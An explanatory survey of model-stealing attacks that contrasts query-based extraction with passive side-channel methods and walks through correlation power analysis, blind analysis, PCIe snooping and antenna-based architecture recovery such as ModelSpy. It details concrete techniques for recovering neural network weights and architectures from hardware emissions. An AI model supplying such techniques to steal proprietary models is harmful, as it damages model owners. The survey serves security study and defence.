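# Passive and active model stealing: attacks that watch a model run and attacks that query it

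## What passive model stealing means

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means copying a trained machine-learning model without its owner's consent. The target is usually a neural network, and the usual motive is to avoid the cost of training one, which *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) puts at up to tens of millions of dollars. Another motive is fraud. For example, someone who wants a face-recognition gate to admit the wrong person can privately use a copy of its model to find an image that fools it, then show that image to the gate.

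Suppose a company has trained a network that sorts X-ray images and rents it out through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends an image and gets back a label. An active thief buys an account, sends many images of her own and keeps the labels. She knows what went into the model and what came out, but nothing about what the machine did in between. A passive thief doesn't open an account, but leaves a recorder running near the company's server while hospitals use the service. This gives him a record of what the machine did, but usually not the images or the labels.

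Her attack is query-based extraction. *T2S* (2026) describes its usual form, in which she trains a second network on her pairs of images and labels until it answers much like the original. This second network is called a surrogate model (some papers write "substitute" or "clone"). According to *T2S*, a surrogate can perform about as well as the original, given enough queries. Its performance also depends heavily on which queries she uses. In a test in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker's images came from collections quite unlike the victim's training data, and the best surrogate reached 40.15 percent accuracy, compared with 85.72 percent for the victim.

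A passive attacker records the model during runs that other people start and sends it no queries. *DeepTheft* (2023) distinguishes passive from active attacks by what they can steal, and holds that queries can produce a model with similar behaviour but cannot reveal how the original is built. That seems too strict, and the attacker's method is a more reliable distinction than what he steals. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that infers features of a network's design from its answers to queries, and mathematical attacks that use such answers to recover the internal numbers of certain simple networks.

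### What there is to steal, and how it leaks

A neural network consists of layers, and a simple layer consists of small units, the neurons. Each neuron computes

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

from its inputs x. Training sets the numbers w and b. Strictly speaking b is a "bias", but both count as weights here. The function g, the activation function, belongs to the architecture, along with the number of layers, their types and sizes, and the way they connect. VGG16, an image classifier and one of three victims in *Hermes Attack* (2020), has 60 layers and 15,001,418 learned numbers. An engineer could write the architecture down on a few pages, and for a public design like this one could simply look it up. Nobody can guess the fifteen million numbers.

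A thief who has a model's architecture and weights has a working copy. A thief who has only the architecture still has to train a surrogate model, but knowing the architecture helps. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* that attacks prepared on a surrogate work better the more closely its architecture matches the victim's.

Running a finished network on a new input is inference. A side channel is a by-product of that computation which carries information about it, and power draw is the textbook case. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the power that an ordinary chip spends on switching as

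P = C · V² · p · f

where C is the electrical load that a gate has to charge, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. These are matters of the chip and its settings. The remaining factor, p, is the probability that a gate goes from 0 to 1, and it depends on the numbers in the calculation. A power meter therefore picks up a little of the data. So does a coil of wire near the chip, because the same currents produce a magnetic field. The time that an operation takes is a further physical side channel. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, set these apart from "logical" side channels such as the pattern of a program's memory accesses.

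A trace is the recording of a side channel over one run. Standaert prints a trace from a smart card encrypting a message with AES, a standard cipher, in which a visible pattern repeats once for each of the cipher's ten rounds. He remarks that this reveals nothing secret, because the number of rounds in this version of AES is public. A neural network's layout, however, may itself be secret. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues recorded a microcontroller running a small network and could count the six neurons of its hidden layer by eye. Counting is easy there because a microcontroller performs operations one after another. Horváth and colleagues note that simple counting of layers often fails on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many operations at once.

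Most attackers therefore need to profile first, which means learning what traces look like on hardware they own before they observe the victim's. The survey by Horváth and colleagues lists access to an identical device among the capabilities common to the attacks it covers. The attack in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), which reads a GPU through a magnetic sensor beside its power cable, can also be profiled on a processor from the same family, though the same platform gives the best results. Attackers can run as many inputs as they like while profiling, but they do so on their own machines, so the attack on the victim can still be passive.

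How much the attacker must learn depends on whether he already has a list of architectures that includes the victim's. If he does, he only needs to pick the right entry, which is called closed-set identification. *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, mentions an attack that matches execution times against templates for two families of image classifier, and notes as a limitation that it works only on known models. Rebuilding an unknown architecture layer by layer is much harder, and a high score on either task is little evidence of success at the other. Closed-set identification can still be very useful to an attacker. Horváth and colleagues point out that a deployed model may use publicly available weights as well as a public architecture, in which case an attacker who recognises the model can download the weights.

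### Two meanings of "passive"

Hardware security researchers distinguished passive from active attacks before anyone stole neural networks. In Standaert's account, an active attack tampers with how the device functions, for instance by inducing errors in the computation, while a passive attack observes the device without disturbing it. The distinction doesn't depend on who supplies the inputs. Standaert treats input selection as a separate step, in which the attacker chooses the inputs if allowed to. If not, researchers generally assume that the attacker can at least see them.

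Readers who know query-based extraction will expect a passive attacker to send no queries. Hardware engineers call an attacker passive if he only measures a device that is working normally, even if he chooses its inputs. The literature on neural networks uses both meanings. *SCA Strikes Back*, in which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues briefly retell their microcontroller work, assumes an adversary who "can query the model with known/chosen inputs and passively observe" the emissions. To the company with the X-ray service, this attacker is a customer who also records emissions with an antenna. The 2018 paper's "passive attacker" likewise only measures a device in normal operation, but may query it with random or chosen inputs. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, the attacker also places a sensor and then sends a query to produce a signal.

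The reverse mismatch also occurs. *DeepTheft* mentions an attack that slows the victim's progress from layer to layer to collect more samples of each. On a strict reading of Standaert, this attack is active because slowing a machine interferes with it, but the slowing doesn't require a query.

Here "passive" means without queries, and tampering goes by its own name. The choice has a practical side. Horvath and colleagues, in *Kraken*, contrast physical attacks with API attacks, which a provider can hinder by limiting the rate of requests or blurring the answers. The contrast holds for an attacker who sends nothing, and also for one who has the device on his own bench and can feed it directly. It is weaker for an attacker whose measurements are physical but whose inputs must arrive through the provider's API, because he needs an account, and the provider can count his requests. (The words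 have yet another use for defences. In *T2S*, an "active" defence is one that alters the model's answers to spoil the training of a surrogate.)

### Inputs, and contact with the machine

Two questions sort the attacks better than the single word does: what the attacker knows about the inputs, and how he touches the machine.

Model stealing attacks that use traces differ in what the attacker knows about the model's inputs, much as attacks in cryptography differ in what the attacker knows about the plaintext. An eavesdropper who has only encrypted messages mounts a ciphertext-only attack. If he also has the original text of some of those messages, it is a known-plaintext attack, and if he can get texts of his choice encrypted, it is a chosen-plaintext attack. In model stealing, the weights correspond to the key, the inputs to the plaintext, and the traces to the ciphertext. The attacker may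 not know the inputs behind his traces, may know them, or may choose them. A known-input attack requires the input behind each trace, whatever those inputs are, while a chosen-input attack works only if the attacker chooses them.

In *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina and colleagues liken recovering a model's weights to recovering a cipher key from known plaintexts. They note that errors matter less to the model thief, because a slightly wrong weight does little harm, while a key with one wrong bit is useless. A model's architecture may also be confidential, whereas a cipher's design is normally public, so a thief who doesn't know the model's inputs can still gain by recovering the architecture. Such a thief can't recover the weights with the standard method, correlation power analysis, because it needs the number that a weight multiplies to predict the leakage each candidate weight would cause.

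Attacks also differ in how much contact the attacker has with the machine. The attacker can stay outside it, run a program on it, wire equipment into it, or disturb it. Attackers outside the machine may still work at very different distances. Xiao and colleagues used an antenna that works from several metres away, while Batina and colleagues used a probe and mechanically opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal. A co-located attacker, whose program shares a physical machine with the victim's model, needs no instruments.

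| Contact with the machine | Inputs unknown | Inputs known | Inputs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside it | Xiao and colleagues: antenna metres from a GPU, for the architecture | Batina and colleagues: probe over a microcontroller, for architecture and weights | Horvath and colleagues: probe over a small GPU, with some inputs set to zero, for weights |
| Running a program on it | *Shape and Substance*: readings of shared hardware, for properties of the inputs | – | An attack described in *TrEEStealer*: search over a neuron's inputs, for first-layer weights |
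| Wired into it | *Hermes Attack*: traffic on the link to the GPU, for architecture and weights | – | – |
| Disturbing it | – | Horvath and colleagues: laser faults to hold part of a sum constant, an idea only | – |

A dash marks a combination that has no example but might still work.

*Shape and Substance* (2026) describes an attack on the private inputs of a model that handles images and text on a local machine, so strictly speaking it is not model theft. It belongs in the table because the attacker has access only to hardware that his program shares with the model, not to the model's outputs. Xiao and colleagues note that earlier attacks recovered architectures from the same position, for example by analysing the use of the processor's cache.

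*TrEEStealer* (2026), which presents an attack on decision trees, describes the attack in the chosen-input column of the same row in its survey of related work. The attacker controls a neuron's input and narrows down the weight by binary search. He also advances the victim's program in small steps while he watches, which comes close to disturbing the program.

*Hermes Attack* looks like an exception to the rule that stealing weights requires inputs. The attacker reads traffic on PCIe, the link between a computer's main processor and its GPU. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that the attack produces a copy with identical architecture and parameters. This is possible because the traffic is unencrypted and the weights themselves cross the link on their way to the GPU, so the attacker can copy them directly rather than infer them from power or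 radiation.

An attacker can disturb the computation instead of controlling the inputs, as with the laser in the bottom row. Recovering weights is easier when most of a sum stays fixed while one term varies, and an attacker who picks the inputs can arrange that. This is not easy in a language model, because each word enters as a fixed list of numbers. Horvath and colleagues suggest that laser faults might force part of the sum to a constant value, but they doubt that this is very practical. Joud and colleagues cite published fault attacks by Breier and others that flip bits in a running network to extract it.

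Some attacks fit more than one row. Batina and colleagues (2018) describe an attack by Hua and others, who read a chip's memory accesses through a hardware Trojan, an extra circuit they had built into the chip. Gupta and colleagues add that the attacker must control a threshold inside the victim's computation, which goes beyond watching.

Of the attacks in the table, those that work with unknown inputs can be passive, those that require chosen inputs cannot, and for those that use known inputs it depends on how the attacker learned them. Batina and colleagues fed their microcontroller random numbers, which counts as a query here. But their method needs no particular inputs, only enough of them and their exact values. If the thief at the X-ray company could obtain the hospitals' images from somewhere and match each one to its trace, he would have the same material without sending anything.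 The microcontroller experiment doesn't show whether he could get the images, because that depends on where he attacks from.

### Copying from other people's questions

A third thief has something in common with each of the other two. Suppose an employee of the X-ray company, or of a firm that relays its traffic, has the service's logs, which contain every image the hospitals sent and every label they got back. He trains a surrogate on those pairs. Like the man with the recorder, he is passive in the sense that he sends no queries, but he doesn't use a side channel. Once he has the pairs, his method is the one that *T2S* describes for ordinary query-based extraction.

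A passive attacker cannot choose the questions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a querying attacker can use early answers to design more informative later queries, and so needs fewer of them, which an attacker with only a log cannot do. However, the hospitals' images are exactly the sort of input the model is meant to handle, whereas the 40 percent clone learned from pictures of other things. A large log could well be better training material than a querying attacker's inputs, though this is an inference from how surrogates learn and not a measured result.

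This section is about side channels and uses logged input-output pairs only for comparison, but such logs could also help a side-channel attacker. An attacker who only records side-channel signals doesn't have the model's inputs. If he obtained a log of the inputs for the runs he recorded, he could attempt a known-input attack on the weights without ever querying the model.

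## What a trace reveals with no inputs, known inputs and chosen inputs

The thief with the recorder outside the X-ray company has traces but no images. He can learn a good deal about the network's design anyway, because an ordinary image classifier does almost the same work for every image. An X-ray of a broken wrist goes through the same layers in the same order as an X-ray of a healthy lung, and each layer performs the same number of multiplications and fetches the same amount of data from memory.

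The convolutional layer, the main building block of image classifiers, shows why. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. For an image of width W and height H, and a kernel of width a and height b that moves s pixels at a time, Horváth and colleagues give the number of positions C and the number of multiplications M as

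C = ((W − a + 1) / s) · ((H − b + 1) / s)

M = a · b · C

Neither formula contains a pixel value or a weight. In the survey's experiment, a 1×4 kernel and a 2×2 kernel ran over 224×224 images on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. With s = 1, the formulas give 198,016 multiplications for the first and 198,916 for the second, a difference of less than half a percent. The two traces look very similar, but their timing differs slightly, and an attacker who has profiled both shapes could use that to tell them apart. The traces of a 3×4 kernel and a 4×3 kernel on 28×28 images were also distinguishable, although each kernel needs exactly 7,800 multiplications, so a trace must reflect more than the amount of arithmetic. For example, different types of layer access memory differently, so each type has its own power pattern.

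The input data does affect the trace. Horváth and colleagues also recorded a network while it classified handwritten digits, and trained a second model that guessed the digit from the radiation alone with 88.60 percent accuracy. But they could not tell the digits apart when they compared the traces by eye. In this experiment, the effect of the data was much subtler than the differences between layers that an attacker uses to read an architecture.

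The data affects the timing of activation functions more strongly. Batina and colleagues timed four functions on a microcontroller, taking 2,000 measurements of each with random inputs. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, took 5.9 to 6.1 microseconds. Softmax, common in output layers, took 724 to 877. One run is enough to recognise either. Sigmoid took 152 to 222 microseconds and tanh took 52 to 211, so a single reading of 180 could come from either. The researchers told sigmoid and tanh apart by how their timing varied with the input, which an attacker who doesn't know the inputs can't do directly. That attacker could still record many runs and notice that some take only 60 microseconds, which would suggest tanh because sigmoid never ran that fast in this test.

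### Models whose work depends on the input

Some models do more work on some inputs than on others, for four common reasons. Some hardware exploits sparsity by skipping multiplications by zero, and the number of zeros after a ReLU depends on the input. Networks with early exits stop at an intermediate layer once they have a confident answer. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of its input through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A language model runs for longer when its prompt or answer is longer.

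In these cases a single trace shows one path through the model. An expert that never ran during the recordings does not appear in them. An attacker with many recordings can partly make up for this, since whatever stays the same across runs probably belongs to the architecture. With a language model, the attacker would look for the repeating block of layers and ignore how often it repeats.

Computation that varies with the data can also help the thief. According to Batina and colleagues, Hua and others obtained weights through zero-skipping. The number of skipped zeros depends on the weights as well as the image, so it reveals information about the weights that a fixed amount of computation would hide.

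### Correlation power analysis

Without such a shortcut, weights are much harder to get than the architecture. A layer whose weights are all 3 performs as many multiplications as one whose weights are all 5. The weights affect only the numbers that pass through the chip, and each of those numbers also depends on the input.

Correlation power analysis deals with this by testing guesses for one weight at a time. The attacker picks a moment when the chip handles a number that depends on one unknown weight w and otherwise only on things he knows, such as the product w·x. For each possible value of w, he calculates the product in every recorded run and predicts how much leakage it should have caused. He keeps the value whose predictions best fit the measurements.

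To predict leakage he needs a rule that turns a number into an expected power reading. The simplest is the Hamming-weight model, in which leakage is proportional to the number of 1 bits:

HW(v) = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

where v₁ to vₙ are the binary digits of v. Batina and colleagues explain why this suits their microcontroller. It sets every wire of its data bus to 0 before each instruction, so the power it draws depends on how many wires must then change to 1. For chips that don't reset in this way, attackers often use the Hamming distance instead, the number of bits that flip between one value and the next.

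The attacker doesn't need to know how many watts a 1 bit costs, because Pearson's correlation coefficient ignores scale and offset. If hᵢ is the predicted leakage in run i and tᵢ the measured leakage, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

A value near 1 means predictions and measurements rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relation.

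Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker has four traces with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3x in binary | 11 | 110 | 1001 | 1111 |
| Number of 1 bits if w = 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5x in binary | 101 | 1010 | 1111 | 11001 |
| Number of 1 bits if w = 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Measured leakage | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

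The measurements average 2.5. For w = 3 the formula gives 2.6 / √(3.0 · 2.3), or about 0.99. For w = 5 it gives 0.7 / √(2.75 · 2.3), or about 0.28. The attacker concludes that the weight is 3.

He would have had more trouble if 6 had been on his list. Doubling a number in binary only adds a zero at the end, so 6x always has as many 1 bits as 3x, and the two candidates correlate equally well with any set of traces. Horváth and colleagues describe the general problem: multiplication and addition are linear, and several candidates can lead to the same predicted power. Attackers often get better results from the running sum in which a layer collects its products, where each step computes

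zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · xᵢ + zᵢ

If the attacker knows the earlier weights, he knows zᵢ, and adding zᵢ to 3x and 6x usually lets him tell them apart. Applying the Hamming-distance model to the change from zᵢ to zᵢ₊₁ can separate candidates further.

Real weights also lie much closer together than 3 and 5. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated the attack on a trained model that classifies small photographs and stores its numbers in 16 bits. They searched roughly the range from −5 to 5, which holds about 35,000 such numbers. For about a quarter of the inputs, on average, a weight and its nearest neighbour give the same product after rounding, so those inputs can't separate them at that step.

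The simulated attacker saw the leakage without noise. Fewer than ten such traces were enough to recover a full AES key, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of this eight-layer network exactly. Qaiss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the cipher's design, which makes a small change in the data spread widely, whereas a small change in a weight changes the product only slightly. An approximate copy, which may be all a thief wants, needed far fewer traces in the same simulations.

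A known-input attack also requires the inputs to each layer being recovered, and the images are the inputs to the first layer only. The second layer multiplies its weights by the first layer's outputs, and *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker generally doesn't know these outputs unless he already has the earlier weights. He has to recover the layers in order, computing each layer's inputs from the weights he has already recovered, so errors can build up.

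### The same traces without the inputs

Without the input row of the table, the attacker still has four readings and can still compute the leakage for any input he imagines, but he can't tell which prediction belongs to which trace. Swapping just the last two readings would raise the correlation to 0.91 for the wrong weight, 5, and lower it to −0.23 for the right one. An attacker who has a log of inputs but matches it carelessly to his traces can be misled in the same way.

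Without the pairing, he knows only that three readings are near 2 and one is near 4. If he knew that the inputs were 1, 2, 3 and 5 in some order, he could rule out a weight of 5, which would have produced bit counts of 2, 2, 3 and 4. He couldn't rule it out if he knew nothing about the inputs, because a weight of 5 with inputs of 1, 2, 4 and 3 gives bit counts of 2, 2, 2 and 4, the same as a weight of 3 gives for the original inputs.

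Cryptographers use such distributions in what they call blind side-channel analysis. AES combines a message byte m with a key byte k and looks up the result in a fixed table S, which gives y = S(m ⊕ k), where ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and yields 1 where they differ. If every m is equally likely, so is every y, whatever the key, so the distribution of y alone reveals nothing about k. In *Using the Joint Distributions of a Cryptographic Function in Side Channel Analysis*, Linge, Dumas and Lambert-Lacroix (2013) instead used HW(m) and HW(y), the number of 1 bits in each byte, because how often each pair of counts occurs does depend on the key.

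Rezaeezade, Yap and colleagues describe the procedure in *Breaking the Blindfold*. The attacker first computes, for each possible key byte, how often each pair of bit counts should occur. He then finds the points in the traces where the chip handles m and y, and converts the power readings there into bit counts. One method is to sort the readings and assign bit counts in the proportions found among the 256 possible bytes, of which one has no 1 bits, eight have one and 28 have two. With 25,600 traces, he would label the lowest 100 readings as 0, the next 800 as 1 and the next 2,800 as 2. He then compares the observed pairs with the table for each key and picks the most likely key.

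The same idea could in principle work on a weight. Suppose the attacker in the example can also see the moment when the chip loads x. In the third run x is 3, or 11 in binary, so the reading for the input is near 2. The reading for the product is also near 2. No whole number with two 1 bits still has two after multiplication by 5, so he can rule out 5 as the weight without knowing x.

However, there appears to be no published blind attack on a neural network's weights. The practical demonstrations that Rezaeezade and colleagues list, including their own, all target cryptographic algorithms. The earlier ones were two attacks on AES running on a simple 8-bit microcontroller, and one on Kyber, a newer encryption standard, by an attacker who also had a clone of the device. By training a neural network on roughly labelled traces, Rezaeezade and colleagues extended blind attacks to noisier 32-bit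 chips, where earlier methods failed on the same data. But they count an attack as a success if the right candidate ranks in the top ten on average, and they used the true bit counts to find the relevant points in the traces, which a real blind attacker couldn't do.

Neural networks would be harder targets. The sorting method assumes that every byte value is equally likely, which is reasonable for encrypted data but not for the pixels of an X-ray. An attacker might estimate the pixels' distribution from public X-rays, but he would also need distributions for the deeper layers, and Qaiss and colleagues found only a few distinct input values in the later layers of their classifier. A weight also has thousands of candidates, many of them nearly indistinguishable, whereas a key byte has 256. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with every input and perfect leakage, and he still couldn't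 recover some weights. A blind attacker has less information, though he might still recover approximate weights, which nobody seems to have tested.

An attacker who doesn't know the inputs also can't easily recover them first and then use them to attack the weights. Batina and colleagues recovered inputs from a single trace, but they already knew the network's weights. In the survey by Horváth and colleagues, the methods that reconstruct an input's exact values by this kind of analysis generally need the architecture and the weights. Methods that need less information recover only partial information, such as an image's silhouette or class, which is not enough for correlation power analysis because it needs the input's actual values.

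### What published attacks assume

The same survey shows how often researchers assume that the attacker knows the inputs. Horváth and colleagues assume that every attacker has the identical device for profiling, can get close to an unprotected device, and can record its power or radiation. Their table of 27 entries lists what else each attack requires. Eleven entries recover weights, and all eleven require known input values. Seven of those also require a known architecture, while the other four recover it first. Of the twelve that recover only architecture, seven require known inputs and five do not. The remaining four entries recover inputs.

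The seven architecture attacks with known inputs may not all need the input values, because the survey has a single category for "the input dimensions and values" and the formulas for a convolutional layer use only the dimensions. An attacker may be able to find the image size in the service's documentation. The five attacks without inputs are better evidence that the attacker doesn't need the values, though only three of them find the types and number of layers. Of the other two, one identifies activation functions and one performs only closed-set identification.

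All eleven weight attacks in the table assume known inputs, largely because they all use correlation power analysis or a close relative, which fails without exact inputs. The survey describes known inputs as a standard assumption in the field. This doesn't rule out a different method, such as a blind attack, that works without known inputs.

The architecture attacks in the table all make a different kind of assumption, that the victim is a fairly common design. Researchers typically consider four activation functions, square kernels with an odd width of at most 11, and a stride (the s in the formulas) of 1 or 2. The measurements of 1×4 and 3×4 kernels tested whether an attacker could drop the assumption of square kernels. Horváth and colleagues conclude that an attacker could, if they profile the additional shapes and accept a larger search space.

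They don't estimate the extra work, but counting the options gives a rough idea. There are six square kernels with an odd width from 1 to 11, 36 kernels if height and width can differ, and 121 if even numbers are also allowed. With two possible strides, the choices for one layer grow from 12 to 242. That is about twenty times as much work if the attacker can determine each layer separately. If the attacker has to test whole networks, the choices for each layer multiply, so ten such layers have about 6 × 10¹⁰ combinations under the narrow assumptions and 7 × 10²³ under the wide ones.

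### What choosing the inputs adds

An attacker who sends queries knows his inputs and can choose them. How much choosing them helps depends on what he gets back.

Suppose a service accepts any number between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if the number is above a secret threshold and "no" otherwise. An attacker who chooses his queries starts at 0.5, then tries 0.75 if the answer is "no" or 0.25 if it is "yes". Each query halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so after ten queries he knows the threshold to within 1/1024, or about 0.001.

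Another attacker sees only random examples with their answers. The threshold must lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", a gap that averages about 2/n with n random examples. He needs roughly 2,000 examples for an average gap of 0.001, and about 4,700 to be 95 percent sure that the gap is no wider than that. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes ten times as many examples, whereas the first attacker needs only three or four more queries.

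In active learning, the learner picks which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran and others connected this field with model extraction in 2020 by treating the thief as a learner who may make up any example and ask for its label. Real models have far more than one number to find, but choosing the inputs can still help. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) searches for inputs that put exactly one neuron on the border between off and on. The network's output has a kink at these inputs, and the shape of the kink reveals the neuron's weights.

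"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that used about three million queries to recover a network's 100,480 weights, each to within about a billionth. The attacker had to know the architecture, send arbitrary inputs and see the full numerical output, computed at high precision. The attack relies on inputs that lie exactly on the border where a neuron switches between inactive and active, and ordinary images in a log would almost never fall there.

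The comparison with the threshold no longer holds once the attacker has traces. An attacker who already knows that the threshold is below 0.6 learns nothing from a "yes" to 0.9, because the service returns only one predictable bit. A trace, however, contains leakage from intermediate values that the final answer hides. When a chip multiplies a weight by a random input, the leakage almost always gives the attacker some information about the weight, whether or not the input lies near a border.

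An experiment by Fillo and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. Their attacker was allowed to choose the inputs, but they drew the varying input at random between −1 and 1 and kept the others fixed. They targeted the first weight in the first layer of a small network on a microcontroller. They recovered all 32 bits of the weight in 99 percent of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more. Locating a threshold that finely from yes-or-no answers to random inputs would take about 17 million answers. The experiment covered only this weight, the easiest in the network to reach, and first required 50,000 profiling traces on the same board. The attacker had to know the exact input values, but choosing them cleverly contributed little to the result.

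Everyday inputs may be better than artificial ones. Qaiss and colleagues repeated their simulated attack with different sets of inputs, using 10,000 traces for each. Uniformly random pixels led to the most errors in nearly every layer, and the gap between them and real-looking photographs widened in the deeper layers. They hypothesize that natural images cause more varied activity deep in the network, which the method needs to tell candidates apart. This would help the thief outside the X-ray company if he ever got hold of the hospitals' images. The simulation had no noise, though, and choosing inputs may matter more on real hardware, where the attacker in *Kraken*, for instance, sets some inputs to zero.

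An attacker can also combine chosen inputs with traces. Many services return only a label, which hides nearly all the detail Carlini and colleagues relied on. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that uses a side channel to learn whether a particular neuron is on or off for a given query. The attacker can then change his input step by step until that neuron switches, as in the search for the threshold. A passive attacker with the same sensor and a log of the images would also learn the neuron's state, but only for the images the hospitals happened to send. If he could read nothing else from the traces, he would know only which side of the neuron's border each image lies on, and would again need thousands of random examples where a querying attacker needs ten.

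## Measurements outside the machine that recover the architecture

ModelSpy, which Xiao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, is the closest published match to the thief with the recorder. In their example, the attacker poses as maintenance staff and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office with an antenna and a radio receiver in his backpack. Behind the wall, a graphics card is running the company's neural network. He sends no queries, has no program on the machine and doesn't touch it. He also doesn't know the model's family, the size of its inputs or how many the card processes at once. From the radio signal he tries to reconstruct the sequence of layers and each layer's settings (hyperparameters), such as the kernel size of a convolution. ModelSpy doesn't try to recover the weights, which Horvath and colleagues pursued with more control over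 the inputs.

### How a network shapes a radio signal

A graphics card's memory clock, memory refresh circuits and voltage regulators all switch at a more or less regular rate, and each acts as a weak radio transmitter. When the processor reads or writes the card's memory, the strength of these transmissions changes. AM radio carries music in the same way, by varying the strength of a steady wave. In simplified form, the signal at the antenna is

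s(t) = c(t) · m(t)

where c(t) is the steady wave that the components produce anyway and m(t) is the memory traffic. A receiver can strip out c(t) and keep m(t).

Each layer moves a different amount of data at a different pace, so the memory traffic m(t) rises and falls in steps that follow the layers. Xiao and colleagues compared the memory traffic inside a card with the radio signal outside it. The two curves rose and fell together but differed in small details because the card's arithmetic and control circuits also affect the signal.

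It isn't clear which component produces the part of the signal that ModelSpy uses. The memory clocks of all five cards in the experiments run above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's range, yet the receiver could pick up the same run of a network anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. The researchers tuned to 5 GHz, just outside the Wi-Fi band. Their mathematical model uses the memory clock as its example and places the strong peaks within 10 MHz of the clock's frequency, so something else, perhaps a voltage regulator, presumably contributes at 5 GHz. The attack works even if the source is unknown, but a defender would need to identify it to fix the hardware.

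Earlier attackers had to get much closer. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and colleagues held a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable, because the cable's magnetic field weakens with the square of the distance. The current in the cable follows the GPU's workload. The GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution, before it starts the next, and the current drops sharply during the brief pause between them. These drops are visible to the eye in the sensor's trace and mark the boundaries between steps.

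In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues picked up radio emissions from a GPU's memory clock from two metres away. On their NVIDIA RTX 2080, the clock leaks at 1,700 MHz, one eighth of the memory's data transfer rate. Manufacturers vary the clock's frequency slightly to meet limits on radio interference, which smears the signal. But the variation repeats, so an attacker can learn its pattern from another card of the same type and undo it. After this correction, the researchers could make out the larger layers of the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18, even through a 16-centimetre drywall.

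Liang and colleagues read much of the signal by eye. A convolution starts with a burst, swells into an arc and ends with a gap. Pooling layers, which shrink the image, are too brief to see, but the researchers could infer one when the next convolution took about half as long as the last. They estimated the other settings from duration. On one input size, a convolution with 3×3 kernels lasted about 14,200 samples if it had 32 kernels, 27,500 if it had 64 and 52,800 if it had 128. Durations were harder to tell apart with 5×5 kernels that move two pixels at a time. These averaged 25,517 samples for 32 kernels and 26,150 for 64, with standard deviations of 190 and 300, so a single run could leave the attacker unsure of the number of kernels. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and give no overall accuracy.

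### Training a network to read the layers

Reading the measurements by eye doesn't scale to deep networks. Xiao and colleagues point out that a 100-layer network with only five types of layer has about 10⁷⁰ possible layer sequences. The same layer can also look different from one network to another, because GPU software has several methods of computing a convolution and selects one automatically. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to read the measurements.

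Such a network needs many example traces, labeled at every moment with the layer that was running. Labeling radio recordings is laborious because the receiver and the GPU don't share a clock. Maia and colleagues ran a short burst of intense computation before each recording, which left a spike in the signal that they could line up with the computer's own log. Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this work by training their network first on memory traffic, which resembles the radio signal. NVIDIA's profiling software can record memory traffic and the current layer together on a card that the attacker owns. They added some noise to these records for the first stage of training, then trained the network on a much smaller set of real radio recordings.

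They generated 2,820 architectures for this. Some were variants of well-known designs (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet for images, BERT for text) and others were random combinations of layers. They used 2,300 for the memory records, 260 for the radio training and 260 for the test, all on five consumer graphics cards. A test recording lasted 0.12 seconds on average and contained 10,000 samples per second after noise removal, so the attacker typically had about 1,200 numbers to work with.

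The reading network assigns a layer type to each moment of the recording. It processes the whole recording at once, so it can use context to resolve ambiguous moments. Eleven small networks then estimate the settings, and the attack uses the most frequent estimate within each layer. Adding the memory records raised the share of moments with the correct layer type from 92.5 to 97.6 percent, and the accuracy of the settings from 86.2 to about 94 percent.

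Maia and colleagues had an additional way to catch errors, which uses the fact that neighbouring layers have to fit together. If a convolution with a k×k kernel receives an image n pixels wide, adds p pixels of padding on each side and moves s pixels at a time, its output has width

n′ = ⌊(n + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The next layer must accept exactly this width. Suppose the first estimates for a layer are a 28-pixel input, a kernel of 5, no padding, a step of 1 and an output of 25. These can't all be right, because the formula gives 24. The method looks for the consistent set of whole numbers with the smallest sum of squared changes. Correcting the output to 24 costs 1. Keeping the output closer to 25 by choosing a kernel of 3, which gives 26, costs 2² + 1² = 5, so the first correction wins. The researchers solve this for all layers together, with the further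 assumption that kernels have odd widths.

### How accurate the reconstructions are

ModelSpy's main results come from an antenna one metre from the computer. Averaged over the five cards, the attack identified the layer type correctly at 97.6 percent of moments and got 94.0 percent of the settings right.

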